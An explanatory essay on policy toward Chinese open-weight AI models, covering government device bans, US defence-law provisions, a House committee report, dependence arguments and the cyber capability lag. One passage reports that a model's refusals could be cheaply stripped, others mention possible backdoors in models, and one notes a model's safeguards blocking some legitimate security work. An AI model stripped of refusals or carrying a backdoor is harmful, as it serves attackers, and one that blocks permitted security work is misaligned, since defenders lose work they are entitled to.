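| Ban on government devices | App and website, sometimes weights | Australia, Taiwan, Texas, US Defense Department | Official data reaching China |
| Ban in government contract work | Any use of the model to carry out the contract | US Defense Department, for DeepSeek | Flaws in software the government relies on |
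| Limits in sensitive infrastructure | Any use in certain operations | Taiwan, for DeepSeek; two House chairmen, for all Chinese models | A faulty or hijacked model disrupting power or water |
| General ban | App, service and weights | Washington considered it and held back | Dependence on a rival |
| Support for domestic open models | No restriction on Chinese models | The same House chairmen | Dependence and lost influence abroad |

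### Government devices and defence contracts

The first bans came within weeks of DeepSeek-R1's release in January 2025 and mainly covered DeepSeek's own app and website. Texas barred the app from state devices on 31 January. Taiwan told government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure not to use DeepSeek, and on 4 February Australia ordered federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and web services from their devices. The Czech government banned the company's products in state administration that July. In Italy, the privacy regulator issued an order against the app to protect the whole public.

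An official who pastes a document into the DeepSeek app sends it to a server in China, so these bans address the risk to official data. They do much less when an agency buys a local supplier's product that contains DeepSeek's weights.

The United States went further in its annual defence policy law, which took effect on 18 December 2025, according to Crowell's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). Section 1532, reproduced in the AI law database AGORA as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to require the removal of any AI developed by DeepSeek from the department's systems and devices. The same applies to AI from High Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek, and from companies in which High Flyer owns at least 20%. Contractors may not use any of this AI on defence contracts, though they can still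 use it for other customers. The secretary can grant waivers for research, testing, counterterrorism and mission-critical work.

Because the law covers any AI that DeepSeek developed, it applies to weights on an isolated Pentagon server as well as to the app. Such a server sends no data to China, so that part of the ban makes sense only as protection against flaws in the model itself.

The law is much weaker on other Chinese developers. Section 1532 only requires the secretary to consider guidance against companies that are based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, under those countries' influence, or on certain US blacklists. Unless the Pentagon issues that guidance, the section does not stop a contractor from using Kimi or Qwen. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) nonetheless summarises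 the section as also banning systems from all four countries. Another section requires guidelines for removing DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' systems.

### Bills that cover products built on Chinese weights

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two proposals that would close the gap in the rules for products built on Chinese models. One is the China FIREWALL Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced on 1 October 2026. It would stop all federal agencies from using or buying models from "foreign entities of concern", and from buying software that relies on such models. An American company that built its product on Qwen could not sell it to the government, even if it ran the model on servers in the United States. The bill makes limited exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.

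The Senate's defence bill for 2027 has a similar provision, Section 1651, which applies only to the Defense Department. It names ten developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. It also covers models substantially derived from a restricted model by fine-tuning, distilling, compressing or merging it. The coding model that Anysphere built on Moonshot's weights would probably count. A model trained on Kimi's answers might also count, even if it contains none of Moonshot's weights.

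Officials would find this hard to enforce. A weights file contains no reliable record of its origins, so the Pentagon would depend heavily on suppliers' declarations.

Neither proposal was law in mid-October. The full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Zhou expects an effect beyond government work in any case, because a company that sells to both agencies and private customers may drop Chinese models altogether.

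### The House chairmen's report

Two Republicans, Andrew Garbarino of the House Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, have made the fullest official case for wider limits. On 20 November 2026 they published "Beijing's AI Playbook", a 50-page report with a classified annex. The inquiry examined the models' origin, data and training, and how companies acquire them, according to the accompanying press release, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026).

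The committees wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere in April and to DoorDash in July, and all three companies supplied documents and briefings. Airbnb uses customised Qwen models for customer support, and DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families. Bot Mutiny read about the first 20 pages and found no allegation there that any of the three had broken the law.

The chairmen make five main findings:

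1. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but the use is hard to track. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading open-model website over the previous year.
2. Companies choose them for their price, flexibility and near-frontier performance. In the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.
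3. Much of China's apparent progress depends on American models. The chairmen cite a joint advisory of 8 September in which the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese developers of industrial-scale distillation.
4. Beijing uses open weights, state money and low prices to make other countries dependent. The chairmen quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe the approach as cheap exports plus "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".
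5. The risks are growing as the models improve, especially in hacking.

These findings vary in strength. The first is well supported for the three companies, but download counts are a poor measure of how much companies use a model. The fourth shows that some people in China hope for dependence, but not that it exists. According to IANS, the committees also cite a July tender for a Chinese military cyber training centre that required DeepSeek. The tender suggests that the army finds the model useful, but it isn't evidence that a copy on an American server is unsafe. The committees accept that a model on American servers is much less likely to pass users' data directly to China.

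*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that House lawmakers' main warning is that removing Chinese models would take years and cost taxpayers billions. They base this on what happened with the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 another House committee called the companies' equipment a threat to American networks, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it.

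DoorDash expects to need up to six months to replace one model and could drop most of the others almost immediately, which supports a milder warning. Replacing software usually doesn't require engineers to climb thousands of towers. Finding it may take longer than replacing it, since anyone can download a model, modify it, rename it and put it in another product. Removing the models across the economy could therefore take years, even if companies that know which models they use need only months.

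The report has 12 recommendations. The main ones would:

- create an American open-weight initiative, so that companies need not choose between expensive closed US models and cheap Chinese ones
- set a standard for recording where a model came from, and introduce an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product
- bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow waivers
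- bar them from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure
- test Chinese models systematically.

The chairmen also want more sharing of threat information, penalties for illicit distillation and joint rules with allies. They urge scrutiny of American firms that sell labelled training data to Chinese laboratories, a trade worth about $500 million a year, according to a Forbes report they cite.

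The committees' own evidence supports the bill of materials most strongly, because Anysphere's customers had no way of knowing that they were using a Chinese model. A bill of materials would also help buyers who do not object to Chinese models but want to know which security tests to repeat.

The infrastructure ban is reasonable if officials define "high-risk functions" narrowly. A model that can open valves or switch off power lines could do serious damage if it had a backdoor, and no test can rule one out. One that summarises maintenance reports on an isolated machine is much less dangerous. But attackers can hijack American models too, so a rule limiting what any model may control would prevent more accidents than one based only on country of origin.

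### The general ban that Washington declined

Kimi K3's launch in July 2026 revived the idea of keeping Chinese models out of the American market. ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports, citing Axios, that Trump administration officials considered regulatory pressure, limits on government purchases and cybersecurity warnings as ways to discourage use of the models without banning them.

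One option was the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign companies that Americans need a licence to supply. The department had examined adding several Chinese laboratories in 2025. Listing them probably would not block American access to their open weights, although ChinaTechNews.com says it would effectively block access to their technology. The list mainly limits what Americans may send to a company, not what they may download from it. Z.ai was already on the list when it released GLM-5.2, and US government testers still ran the weights on their servers.

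By mid-October the administration had added none of the Chinese open-weight developers in response to the distillation allegations, according to Zhou. David Sacks, who has advised Donald Trump on AI, suggested that companies' own defences reduced the need for government action. Anthropic had just reported that new safeguards had reduced by 90% to 99% the reasoning text that outsiders could extract from Claude.

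Congress has not passed a general ban. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in January 2025 that would have prohibited imports of AI technology from China, possibly including downloaded weights.

A ban of this kind would address the fear of dependence better than any narrower measure, but it would be hard to enforce. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) writes that developers lose control once they publish the weights, and that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Large cloud companies are one likely chokepoint, because the biggest models need rented servers. A ban could make those companies stop offering Kimi, but officials would struggle to detect a small Qwen model on an office computer.

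### Dependence against cost and openness

One argument for limits, made by the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), is that widespread use of Chinese AI gives the Communist Party leverage and spreads its ideology and security weaknesses "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". Thousands of products built on one base model may share its flaws, and an attacker who finds a shared flaw can use it against all of them.

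A company that relies on a Chinese open-weight model also depends on its supplier for new versions. It can keep the weights it has, but after two years it would be using an old model, with staff and software suited only to that model family. By then the supplier could have changed the licence or stopped releasing weights. On 16 October, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The proposal covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology but exempts access through an API. If China applied it to published weights, foreigners could still use new models by sending their data to the developer, but could no longer download the models and keep their data at home.

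Chinese open-weight models also raise concerns about influence. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* calls Chinese laboratories the global default for open weights. Developers in India or Brazil who build on Qwen learn its tools and start from its political assumptions, and an American ban would give them no reason to switch. The institute proposes a safe harbour for American open weights, which would protect developers from legal liability if they meet certain conditions.

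Opponents of bans point out that nobody can recall downloaded weights. This protects users, because the Chinese government cannot turn off a model running on a US server. It also means that criminals would keep using DeepSeek after a ban, while law-abiding users such as banks would delete their copies.

Companies most often argue from cost. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance has asked Congress to preserve access to these models, claiming that lower AI costs benefit industries of every kind. Chinese experts in Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) likewise warned that political pressure would raise costs for American companies and consumers. Costs would rise for some companies but not all. A customer who pays Moonshot by the token could switch to GPT-6.2 Sol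 and might even pay less. Airbnb would face a bigger change, since it has trained Qwen on its own support cases and runs it through an American provider, and would have to repeat that work with another open model.

The last argument is that outsiders can inspect open-weight models, as CrowdStrike did with DeepSeek-R1, but not closed ones. Inspection doesn't guarantee that a model is safe, but the ability to inspect it is a stronger reason for the systematic testing the chairmen called for than for a ban.

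On balance, narrow limits are better justified than a general ban. Bans on the app protect official data with little downside, and a contract rule lets the government protect its own systems while leaving other buyers free to choose. A general ban would most burden companies that already keep their data in the United States.

### Who gains from each rule

Anthropic and OpenAI compete with Chinese developers and would probably win customers if Congress restricted Chinese models. Both have supplied allegations of distillation, and the committees consulted leading American developers during their inquiry. The chairmen's comparison of Z.ai's newest model with Claude Mythos Preview comes from Anthropic, although they also cite the government's finding that the Z.ai model was the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

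Nvidia has the opposite interest. It sells chips, so it benefits when more companies run their own models, whoever developed them. It has also invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American start-up that makes open-weight models, and would gain if Washington funded alternatives to Chinese ones. Hosts such as Fireworks and Databricks sell access to Chinese models and would lose products under a general ban. Amazon has reasons to favour either side, because it has hosted DeepSeek's models and now offers a competing model.

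Beijing also has an interest, because it wants Chinese models to spread. Global Times, a state newspaper, has expressed concern about American consumers' bills, which fits that aim. Such interests don't make a claim false, but they are a good reason to prefer evidence that others can check, such as test results on public weights.

### The lag as preparation time

AISI, the UK's AI testing body, sees open-weight models' lag in hacking ability as time for defenders to prepare. A company with a closed model that can find and exploit software flaws can decide who uses it, watch for abuse and offer it to defenders first. Once an open-weight model reaches the same level, attackers can use it without supervision, and its refusals offer little protection. The House chairmen report that someone could cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400.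 Defenders therefore need to find the flaws in their own software, write fixes and get users to install them before the open model is released.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it to selected defenders. Z.ai followed 143 days later with the weights of GLM-5.3, which Anthropic considers comparable at building complete attacks. If a software company with access to Mythos Preview from the first day needed 60 days to find and fix its flaws, and its customers needed another 60 to install the fixes, they would finish 23 days before GLM-5.3 came out.

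Most defenders had less time. They had 80 days, because the first public model with about the same general ability, Claude Fable 5, came out 63 days after Mythos Preview was announced. A company that started when Fable 5 came out and followed the same schedule would finish 40 days late. The delay may be longer, because Fable 5's safeguards block some security work.

The relevant measure is the forward lag, the time until an open model catches up with today's frontier. AISI's estimate of four to seven months is based on older models, so it can only suggest how long the next lag will be. The chairmen write that the assumption of a safe six-month lag "no longer holds" in cybersecurity. The 143-day figure for the Z.ai model supports this, although Barry estimated six to seven months for the same model. Planning for the shorter lag is sensible because a defender who prepares too early loses little.

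If the lag shrinks, early access for defenders becomes more valuable, and so does each week that a developer holds back its weights. Z.ai's two-week delay lengthened the GLM-5.3 window from 129 days to 143. Barring American companies from using Chinese models doesn't lengthen the window, because it doesn't affect attackers. The chairmen cite breaches at several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October, in which an attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. An American procurement rule would not have prevented them. A ban without an exception for security research could also hurt defenders, who may want to test their systems with the same model that attackers have.

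CNAS argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do rather than by how far they lag behind the US frontier. Kimi K3 was well short of the frontier in July, but it could already take over a small, poorly defended simulated network. The owner of a network like that has no time left to prepare, even if the best American model is far more capable.

### American and European alternatives

The chairmen want American open models that companies can use instead of Chinese ones, and two came out in the last quarter of 2026. Reflection AI released its first open model, Beam, in early October. Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion at a time, less than a quarter of the 104 billion that Kimi K3.1 Pro uses, so it should be much cheaper to run.

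Amazon's Ergo followed on 1 December and is the more capable option by Raschka's measure. It roughly matches Claude Fable 5 from June, which puts it nearly three months behind K3.1 Pro.

Ergo may make up for this on price. On Amazon's own coding test it solved 65% of the tasks, against 85% for Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost (The Rundown AI, December 2026). If that is the cost of the whole test, each solved task cost about 13% as much as with Opus 5.5:

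(0.1 / 0.65) / (1 / 0.85) = 0.13

K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Opus 5.5 for new input and output, but the saving is smaller on long jobs with a lot of cached text. Ergo is therefore probably several times cheaper than K3.1 Pro for coding tasks that both can do. However, Amazon chose the test, and K3.1 Pro did better on two other coding tests.

Mistral Large 4 suits European buyers who don't want to depend on China or the United States for their model. It has about a trillion parameters, which would take up 500 gigabytes at four bits each. It would fit on one server with eight H200 chips, while K3.1 Pro needs two such servers, so the rent would be about $24 an hour instead of $48. Size alone doesn't determine how capable a model is, so a buyer should test both models on the same work before choosing.

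For a company like Airbnb, three months of progress may make no difference to support call summaries. A company that builds coding tools would notice it sooner. If Congress required federal suppliers to replace K3.1 Pro with Ergo, the suppliers would lose some ability on hard tasks, but many might pay less for easier ones.
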